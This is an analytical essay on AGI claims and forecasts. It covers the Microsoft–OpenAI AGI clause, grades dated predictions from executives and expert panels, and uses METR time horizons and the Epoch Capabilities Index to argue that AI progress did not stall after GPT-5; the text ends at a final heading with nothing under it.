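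The history of the contract partly supports them. OpenAI publicly defined AGI as outperforming people at most valuable work, but in documents for investors it defined AGI as the ability to make a certain profit. Leaders of both companies also disparaged the idea while negotiating over it. In February 2025 Nadella said it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for Microsoft to claim an AGI milestone. That August, Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". Two months later, as The Decoder pointed out, the companies signed an agreement that depended on the term.

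But Microsoft is a poor example of an investor won over by promises of AGI, because it first invested mainly out of fear of Google. While negotiating a further investment in February 2021, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The original clause also gave Microsoft less than an ordinary licence would have, since it excluded AGI, the technology OpenAI was promising to build. Hanna and Bender's argument may apply better to SoftBank, whose head, Masayoshi Son, publicly linked the Stargate data centres to AGI.

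Companies need to be more careful in filings than in speeches. Microsoft states in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the American securities regulator, that AI "is fundamentally transforming productivity for every individual, organization, and industry". Taken literally, this is an exaggeration, but it concerns the effects of products already in use and does not depend on AGI. Microsoft also warns readers not to rely too heavily on its statements about the future. A 1995 American law gives listed companies some protection from shareholders' lawsuits over forecasts that carry suitable warnings, but not over statements of present fact. A company therefore takes less legal risk in forecasting AGI than in telling shareholders that it has built it. Even the claim to have built it would be hard to prove false, though, unless the company had defined AGI.

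### What an interested person's statement is worth

People who stand to gain from a claim can still be right. OpenAI needed investors to believe that its research would lead to valuable products, and its revenue grew tenfold between 2023 and 2025. Executives may also know more than their critics, because they have seen models that their companies haven't released.

A speaker's incentives matter because they affect how likely he is to make a statement even if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has built AGI, and then its chief executive, who would profit from saying so, declares that it has. If he would do this 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 and the probability reaches 27%. Now suppose the declaration comes instead from an executive who would lose money by making it, and who would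 make it 50% of the time if it were true but only 5% of the time if it were false. Starting from the same 20%, the odds rise tenfold and the probability reaches 71%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a statement is better evidence when making it costs the speaker money than when he profits from it.

Nadella's scepticism is weak evidence that AGI had not arrived, because it was in Microsoft's interest. At the time, a declaration of AGI would have ended the company's access to new OpenAI models. 陆 reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and estimates that this was about 70% of its AI revenue. Nadella was probably right, though. Demis Hassabis, whose company had no part in the contract, was still saying in January 2026 that AGI was not here, though by a demanding definition. Nadella's objection to companies declaring that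 they had reached AGI was also reasonable, since the contract still allowed OpenAI to do so without an outside check.

Altman's remark is harder to interpret. The contract gave him a reason to talk up AGI, and he did the opposite. But he also needed Microsoft to approve OpenAI's restructuring, and the two companies signed a preliminary agreement on it in September 2025. Playing down AGI may have helped the negotiations, or he may have meant what he said.

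An executive's incentives are often hard to know. The $100 billion definition was secret for at least a year, and the public could not read the 2019 contract until the trial. Anyone who judged Altman's or Nadella's statements in 2023 therefore did not know what declaring AGI would cost or earn their companies. The clause had been gone for five months when executives declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, so it no longer gave them a motive. They still had products to sell and shareholders to please, so their declarations need support from tests that people outside the companies can check.

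## Executives' dated predictions and how they came out

Outsiders can check a dated prediction without access to a company's contracts or unreleased models. The check is fair only if the grader sets the rules before looking at the results.

### How the grading works

The table below uses each speaker's original words and sets the deadline at the latest date those words allow. "Met" means that everything predicted happened by the deadline, and "partly met" means that some of it did. Predictions that give only the earliest date something could happen are not graded, because no outcome can prove them wrong. A flat prediction that something won't happen fails if it ever does. The same rules apply to sceptics and executives.

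Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes the annual State of AI Report, also counts a forecast as right only if every part of it comes true. According to a Korean blog post, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), two of the ten forecasts in his 2025 edition were right by that standard, five were partly right and three were wrong. Benaich's 2026 edition ends with the forecast "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to grade it by his rule.

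| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | What had happened by mid-November 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, or "within two years" | April 2026 | In January 2026 Musk moved the date to the end of that year | Missed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Coding agents did real work, with little sign of a wider effect | Partly met |
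| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | A manager claimed nearly 100% in January 2026, but only at Anthropic | Missed |
| Amodei, October 2024 | "Powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 | None | – | No grade |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI doing most software engineering from start to finish in 6 to 12 months | January 2027 | – | Not yet due |
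| Musk, January 2026 | AGI by the end of the year | End of 2026 | – | Not yet due |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI), February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks in 12 to 18 months | August 2027 | – | Not yet due |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia), March 2024 | AI doing well on every test people can devise within five years | March 2029 | – | Not yet due |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2026 | AGI in five to ten years | January 2036 | He shortened this to two or three years in October | Not yet due |
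| Gary Marcus (sceptic), January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | End of 2025 | No system met the usual definitions | Met |
| Marcus, on a July 2025 forecast | AI solving major open problems in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | None needed | AI solved many open problems, though experts are still checking the most famous result | Missed, if the proofs hold |
| Andrej Karpathy (formerly of OpenAI), October 2025 | AGI about a decade away | About 2035 | – | Not yet due |

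Musk's first prediction is the clearest failure. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes the version that ended in 2025. In the same interview Musk also said "within two years", according to HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk* (2024), and the table uses that later deadline. He had previously expected AGI in 2029, as Cheddar noted at the time. By January 2026 he was predicting it for the end of that year, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), which concedes that it hadn't happened by the end of 2025. His bolder claim, quoted in Inquirer's *Elon Musk* (2024), that AI will probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029, has three years left.

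Altman's prediction is harder to grade. He wrote in a January 2025 blog post, covered in NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025), that "we may see" the first agents join the workforce that year and materially change companies' output. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes mixed results. OpenAI and Perplexity launched browsers with built-in agents that struggled to attract users, and OpenAI's shopping feature produced disappointing results for Walmart, but agents did much better at coding and research. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). That seems harsh, since the "first" agents only had to start work somewhere, and they did so in software companies. Marcus had predicted that agents would be much hyped in 2025 but unreliable outside narrow uses, which describes the year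 at least as well.

Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Even if he was right, this was about four months after the six-month deadline, at a company that builds and sells the tool. The 90% prediction was wrong for programming in general and a little early even for Anthropic.

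His better-known forecast avoids this problem because it has no deadline. In an October 2024 essay, he described "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. He said it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He has since made a forecast that can be graded in the table. At Davos in January 2026, Observer reports, he said AI would be able to handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months. That deadline is about two months away.

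None of the three executive predictions that have come due was fully right. The Ledger's tally is similar, with one of five settled forecasts correct, that an AI would win gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But the Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", a sample that will include more than its share of bad ones. The sceptics' success is also less impressive than it looks. Marcus correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, but anyone who makes the same prediction each year will be right until AGI arrives.

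### Forecasts from people with less to sell

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described the first results from the panel, which then had 339 experts. Most of the experts' forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views on AGI as of April and May 2026.

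AI Impacts surveys a different group, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in one journal. Its latest round went to 19,874 email addresses and produced 1,580 usable responses, according to Portfolio. Metaculus is a website where anyone can post and revise forecasts. To count as the first general AI system in its question, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test against expert judges, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car from instructions. The AI Futures Project is a small group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years.

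| Who answered | What has to happen | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | A commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel agrees | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
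| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | Machines, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| Nearly 2,000 Metaculus contributors, early 2026 | One system passes all four tests | 2033 |
| 103 researchers polled by Cybernews, October 2026 | A system does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for | 2029–2031 |
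| AI Futures' authors, November 2026 | A company would get more from AI researchers alone than from the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 |

The Metaculus date deserves some caution because its source, a TechBullion article, misdates AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The Cybernews range is the median answer in the results Playtech reported. There, 46.6% of respondents said that AGI existed or was at most two years away, so the median fell in the next option, three to five years.

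### Why the dates are decades apart

The questions differ most in how much they require. AI Futures' milestone covers one occupation, AI research, while the LEAP question covers every office job, from tax law to nursing administration. A system could easily reach AI Futures' milestone years before it met LEAP's. The Metaculus question covers much less paid work than LEAP's, but it also requires assembling a model car, which could delay the date if robotics lags.

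Differences in definition don't fully explain the gaps between forecasts, though. Read literally, the AI Impacts question is harder to satisfy than LEAP's because it covers physical work, allows no exceptions, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. LEAP's question leaves out physical work, exempts a tenth of the tasks, and allows the system to cost five times as much as a person. Yet LEAP's experts gave a date eight years later. They may have allowed time for someone to sell the system and for most of the panel to agree that it qualified. Many respondents also probably answer from a general sense of how fast AI is moving, without working through the definition. That would help explain the 56-year gap between the answers to AI Impacts' questions about tasks and about occupations.

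The LEAP median of 2050 also looks earlier than it is because it applies only if most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so 62.5% falls halfway between, in about 2057. This is only roughly right, because it treats the panel's medians as the views of a single person. But a date nearer 2057 than 2050 gives a fairer comparison with surveys that have no such condition.

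Small changes in wording can also mislead people who report the results. In an earlier round, LEAP asked what share of the panel would later say that a rapid-progress scenario had happened. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues against treating the answers as the probability of that scenario. Someone certain that progress would be moderate could still correctly answer 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

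The results also depend on who was asked. AI Impacts says its survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Those researchers see new models first, though they also have more reason to believe in them. People who choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus are probably more interested in it than the average computer scientist. AI Impacts' survey also predates all the models of 2025 and 2026.

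Some forecasters with no AI product to sell still want to influence public opinion. The forecasters at AI Futures argue for pausing or slowing development, and an early predicted date strengthens their case. But they lose credibility if they are wrong, and they have published detailed accounts of their errors.

### AI Futures' changing dates

According to Observer, AI Futures assessed its scenario in February 2026 and found that progress was running at about two-thirds of the expected pace. At that rate, a development it had expected in 30 months would take 45. AI Futures moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved only slightly earlier.

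Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. They now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. For comparison, the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

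The main reason for the change was a report by METR, which tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that means AI sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In August, AI Futures' most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November.

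The new date depends heavily on that estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, the same calculation would put AI's contribution at only about 1.2, which is what AI Futures thinks METR's figures might imply for as early as May. Other methods in the update give dates as late as mid-2028, and several of them extrapolate from Anthropic's reports about its staff and research. AI Futures also says that it published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Its change of view is informative because it had recently expected slower progress, but the evidence is only weeks old and comes largely from one company.

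Other forecasters had considered a similar possibility. In a small pilot survey by METR (2025), eight experts in forecasting AI gave a 20% chance that progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. METR's latest estimate is below that threshold, so neither forecast has been contradicted yet.

### Where the experts were too slow

Experts have made their clearest mistakes about mathematics. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal that it won in July 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The median respondent to AI Impacts' survey expected that in about 2054 AI would solve a major open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems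 in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to confirm it.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) makes this comparison and also reports hundreds of solutions to less famous problems. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, counts his own forecast of a 7% chance by the end of 2027 among the failures. Murphy and colleagues' panel did better than these figures suggest, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If OpenAI's proof holds, those experts were right to think this more likely than not, but they probably expected it to take longer.

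Forecasts of test scores went out of date even faster. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. His forecast for the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was 23%, again well above average. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

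In April and May 2026, LEAP's members predicted the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, at an 80% success rate rather than the usual 50%. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. About five-sixths of the gain experts had expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks.

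The superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which predicted faster research progress than occurred, underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's run rate was around $65 billion.

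Todd thinks he went wrong partly because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about its panel in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, saying that benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

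AI Impacts' surveys show the same bias over a longer period. The median date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If forecasters use everything they know, new evidence should move their dates later about as often as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction are a small sample, and the respondents changed between rounds, but the revisions suggest that researchers have been slow to recognize how fast AI is improving and that the next survey may give an earlier date again.

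These errors mostly concern tests and sales. Companies can train models for a test with clear answers, but an AI system may need new procedures, legal approval and information that nobody has written down to do a whole job. One LEAP expert, quoted by Gizmodo, said that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". Most LEAP forecasters expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. A panel can therefore greatly underestimate progress on FrontierMath and still be right about when AI will match professionals in every office.

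### Are executives worse forecasters?

Executives and experts can't be ranked properly because they have not answered the same questions. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad medal a 2.3% chance, and it was won, so their score is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, which is close to the worst possible. If Musk's "probably" meant 70%, the score for his failed prediction is 0.7², or 0.49. This doesn't make Musk the better forecaster, because the superforecasters answered many other questions, and events that deserve a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 times. Executives also seldom give probabilities, and they choose which predictions to make.

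Todd argues that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. He says someone who expected their six-month forecasts to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well. Amodei's forecast about code fits this rule if he meant companies like his own, but not yet if he meant all programmers. The rule can't be tested on Musk yet, since three times the wait he first gave would last until spring 2029. Todd had also argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and many of the questions he uses concern tests on which AI has improved unusually fast.

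Executives predicted general intelligence and AI's effect on ordinary work too early, while experts and superforecasters predicted milestones in mathematics, programming tests and revenue too late, sometimes by more than the executives were early. An executive's date is best read as the earliest plausible one, and an expert panel's median for a test score as probably late. Neither record shows when AGI will arrive, because the experts' errors come from narrower questions and most of the executives' deadlines have not yet passed.

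## GPT-5 and the verdict that progress had stalled, 2025–2026

Like the forecasters who set their dates too late, a number of commentators underestimated AI progress in 2025. They concluded that it was stalling after OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and many users disliked it. We can check that conclusion against two measures of ability that cover the years before and after the release.

### What OpenAI promised and what users found

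Sam Altman had done much to raise expectations. In January 2025, TIME reported, he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He did not claim to have built it, and when rumours spread later that month that OpenAI secretly had, he told people to calm down, as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (2025). The evening before GPT-5's launch on 7 August, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from Star Wars. At the launch, he compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to a "PhD level expert in anything".

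Within hours of GPT-5's release, users were posting examples of its mistakes. Some complained about the new router, which sent each question to either a quick model or a slower one that reasons at length. Others missed GPT-4o, which they had found warmer and which OpenAI had withdrawn. More than 4,000 of them signed a petition to get it back, according to Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, and OpenAI restored it. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch, according to Roytburg's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (2025). He also predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, so the bad reviews had not changed his belief in scaling.

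Much of this reaction had little to do with whether AI was still improving, since a model can become colder in manner while getting better at mathematics. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% in an hour, but that bet was about OpenAI's lead over its rivals, who might have been improving quickly. Goldman had asked in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (2025) whether the model would be enough to keep the company ahead. Commentators soon drew a broader conclusion. Newport judged GPT-5 slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others, and asked whether AI would get much better at all. The subheading of Wilkins' *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI* described progress as "slowing down to a crawl".

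Some of the people who had promised AGI also changed their tone. Fortune (2025) described a "vibe shift" towards pragmatism and included Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years. When CNBC asked Altman whether GPT-5 brought AGI closer, he gave the answer quoted earlier, that AGI is "not a super useful term". His reason, according to Newsio, which republished CNBC's report, was that companies define it differently. Their definitions also differed in January, when he was confident he knew how to build it. He was more specific about what GPT-5 lacked. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*, he said it could not keep learning after its release, an ability he considered part of AGI.

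### The sceptics' case

Marcus argued in *GPT-5*, an essay he published within days of the launch, that the model was another incremental advance. He granted that it was "not a terrible model" and that it had answered several of his test questions correctly, but he complained that it failed in the same ways as its predecessors. It lost track of the rules of chess, confused parts and wholes in pictures, and stated falsehoods with confidence.

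Marcus thinks these failures have a common cause, which he calls distribution shift. A neural network does well on cases that resemble its training data and badly on cases that differ from them in kind. More data widens the range of cases it can handle, but it still does badly outside that range. If he is right, a larger model will make fewer mistakes in familiar work but still fail unpredictably when something new comes up, as happens in most jobs. He wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and models of the world, and he thought the half a trillion dollars spent on scaling had tested it fairly.

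Marcus's newest evidence was a study in which researchers at Arizona State University called step-by-step reasoning in language models "a brittle mirage" outside the range of their training. He took the finding to apply to the newest and most capable models. But the researchers had trained small models from scratch on artificial puzzles so that they could control what the models had seen. Their study shows the weakness clearly, but it is a poor guide to how much that weakness limits a model like GPT-5, whose training data cover far more.

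Before GPT-5 appeared, Marcus published a list of the faults he expected it to have. At the end he revealed that he had written nearly all of it in 2022 about GPT-4 and replaced the name. Reusing the list neatly showed that the old problems remained, but criticism that fits both models equally well doesn't measure the progress between them.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving research, made a different argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that October. He put AGI about a decade away, because agents could not yet learn continually or use computers well enough to replace an employee. At Tesla he had seen how long it takes to turn an impressive demonstration into a dependable product. In his experience, a system may work 90% of the time early on, but raising that to 99% takes about as much work again, and so does going from 99%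 to 99.9%.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, doubted that the approach behind GPT-3 and GPT-4 could continue. In a conference talk in December 2024, he said that training ever-larger models on ever more text would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to learn from. A year later he told Patel that an age of scaling had run from about 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research. He was puzzled that models did well on hard tests but poorly in ordinary use. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the user points out the second. Sutskever took this as a sign that models generalise much worse than people, which is close to Marcus's view. He still expected a system that learns as well as a person within five to twenty years.

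Karpathy and Sutskever were both doubtful about timing and method. Neither claimed that progress had stopped.

Many researchers shared the doubts about method. In the survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence mentioned at the start, 76% of those who answered thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. AAAI (2025) reports that 67% of the 475 participants worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and that about a fifth were students. Participants could choose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people.

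Of the respondents who answered the question on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which supports Marcus. But the AGI question does not specify what counts as a current approach. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only six months before the results appeared, and some respondents might have considered that kind of training more scaling while others considered it new. The answers also did not measure how fast AI was improving.

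### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon does measure that, for one kind of work. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people whose times set the scale have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result, and runs each AI agent six times on every task. It then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

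The formulas that METR (2026) published in a note on its statistics imply this curve:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. Each fourfold increase in length divides the odds by four, so k is 1. The 50% horizon is two hours, four times the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time.

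A second agent might have the same two-hour horizon with k at 0.6. With its flatter curve, it would sometimes succeed at very long tasks, but its success rate would be below 80% on anything over 12 minutes. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it would much prefer the first agent, though a chart of 50% horizons would show the two as equal.

The 50% figure also averages over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only ones where running it again would help.

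### GPT-5 on METR's scale

When GPT-5 launched, METR measured its horizon at 137 minutes. The forum user tdko compared this with 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released the month before, and 92 minutes for OpenAI's own o3, released in April. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had introduced the measure and found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019. Extending that trend from o3's 92 minutes gives 133 minutes at GPT-5's release date, four minutes less than METR measured.

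The same study suggested that the trend may have sped up in 2024. If horizons had been doubling every four months, GPT-5 should have reached about 175 minutes. Its actual result did not suggest a stall. GPT-5 was on the long-run trend and perhaps somewhat below the recent one, but METR's margin of error, about a factor of two in either direction, was too wide to tell the difference.

The estimate for GPT-5 later rose without any change in the model. In January 2026 METR introduced a new set of tasks with more long ones, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, to 214 minutes, and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). Because estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. A reader who saw only the new doubling time might have mistaken this revision for faster progress.

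METR then found that its program had mistakenly included an extra penalty term when fitting the curves until 3 March 2026. Removing the term lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The first three rows of the table below predate the correction. The next three are corrected values that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file.

| Model | Release or test | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
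|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | – | 3.1 hours |

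The intervals are very wide. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) said that Opus 4.5's true horizon might be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours, and that small differences between leading models mean little. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is above 60 hours because METR had too few tasks hard enough to make it fail. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with that set of tasks, which is why Mythos Preview has only a lower bound.

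Even so, the series rules out a stall after GPT-5. The interval for Opus 4.6, six months later, starts at 5.3 hours, about one and a half times GPT-5's central estimate. Opus 4.6's central estimate is more than three times GPT-5's. These comparisons are a little firmer than the separate intervals suggest, because the same odd tasks tend to raise or lower all the models' scores together.

METR has since added much longer tasks, and it published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. These two figures are consistent, since going from 214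 minutes to 40 hours in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and Astra is an elevenfold increase, or a doubling every 3.7 months.

*METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the January revision, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. It calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which is training that strengthens whatever worked. Reinforcement learning had been a small part of the computing budget, so companies could increase it much faster than the budget as a whole. Once it became a large part, the post argued, it could grow only as fast as the budget. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's results by November, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. The reasoning is sound enough that a slowdown may still come.

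### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks are mostly about software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader, combining results from many benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Different models have taken different tests, so a simple average would favour models that took easier ones. Epoch AI therefore jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, choosing the values that best fit all the scores.

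The expected score on a test is again a logistic curve:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty on the same scale, and s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If D is 150 and s is 0.1 (both invented here), a model with an index of 142 should score 31%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 167 should score 85%. A new model that has taken only some of the tests can still get an index, because other models' results already determine how hard those tests are.

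Epoch AI's scale uses arbitrary units, set so that GPT-5 scores 150, and no score on it stands for AGI. The differences between models' scores are what matter. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

Extending the recent trend of 14 points a year from o1 gives about 152 for August 2025. GPT-5 scored less than two points below that, a gap of about six weeks of progress, so users who felt it was slightly late might have been right. The index then rose 17 points in the thirteen months from GPT-5 to Astra. That is nearly 16 points a year, so progress was faster after the supposed stall than between GPT-4 and GPT-5, when the index rose 10 points a year.

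Unreleased models may be improving faster still. METR's study of Anthropic, which had persuaded AI Futures to bring its dates forward, used a similar index and found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats. The index contains tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi finds the result unsurprising but concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump at Mythos.

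### How an ordinary advance came to look like a failure

GPT-4 had seemed a huge step because most people had used little between it and GPT-3. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3, and its rivals released many more models. METR's horizon grew about 60-fold over that period, but people experienced the gain gradually. Ten releases that each lengthen the horizon by half would multiply it 58-fold, though none would look revolutionary by itself. Marcus compared GPT-5 with Grok 4, "last month's flavor of the month", but almost any model would look incremental next to one released four weeks earlier.

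The name GPT-5 also gave people reason to expect another jump in scale like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had not made one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. At the time, spending money on further reasoning training improved a model more than spending the same amount on a larger text training run, so OpenAI gave a smaller model more reasoning training. The smaller model was also cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users.

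This weakens Marcus's argument that GPT-5's disappointing performance showed pure scaling would not lead to AGI, because GPT-5 was not a test of pure scaling. GPT-5 fits Sutskever's account better, since OpenAI had found something more worthwhile than another large increase in text and parameters. The sceptics wrongly assumed that if one source of improvement was running out, overall improvement would slow down.

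Finally, Altman had told people to expect an expert in everything, and they judged GPT-5 by that promise, which went well beyond what either trend would have implied for August 2025.

### What the trends leave open

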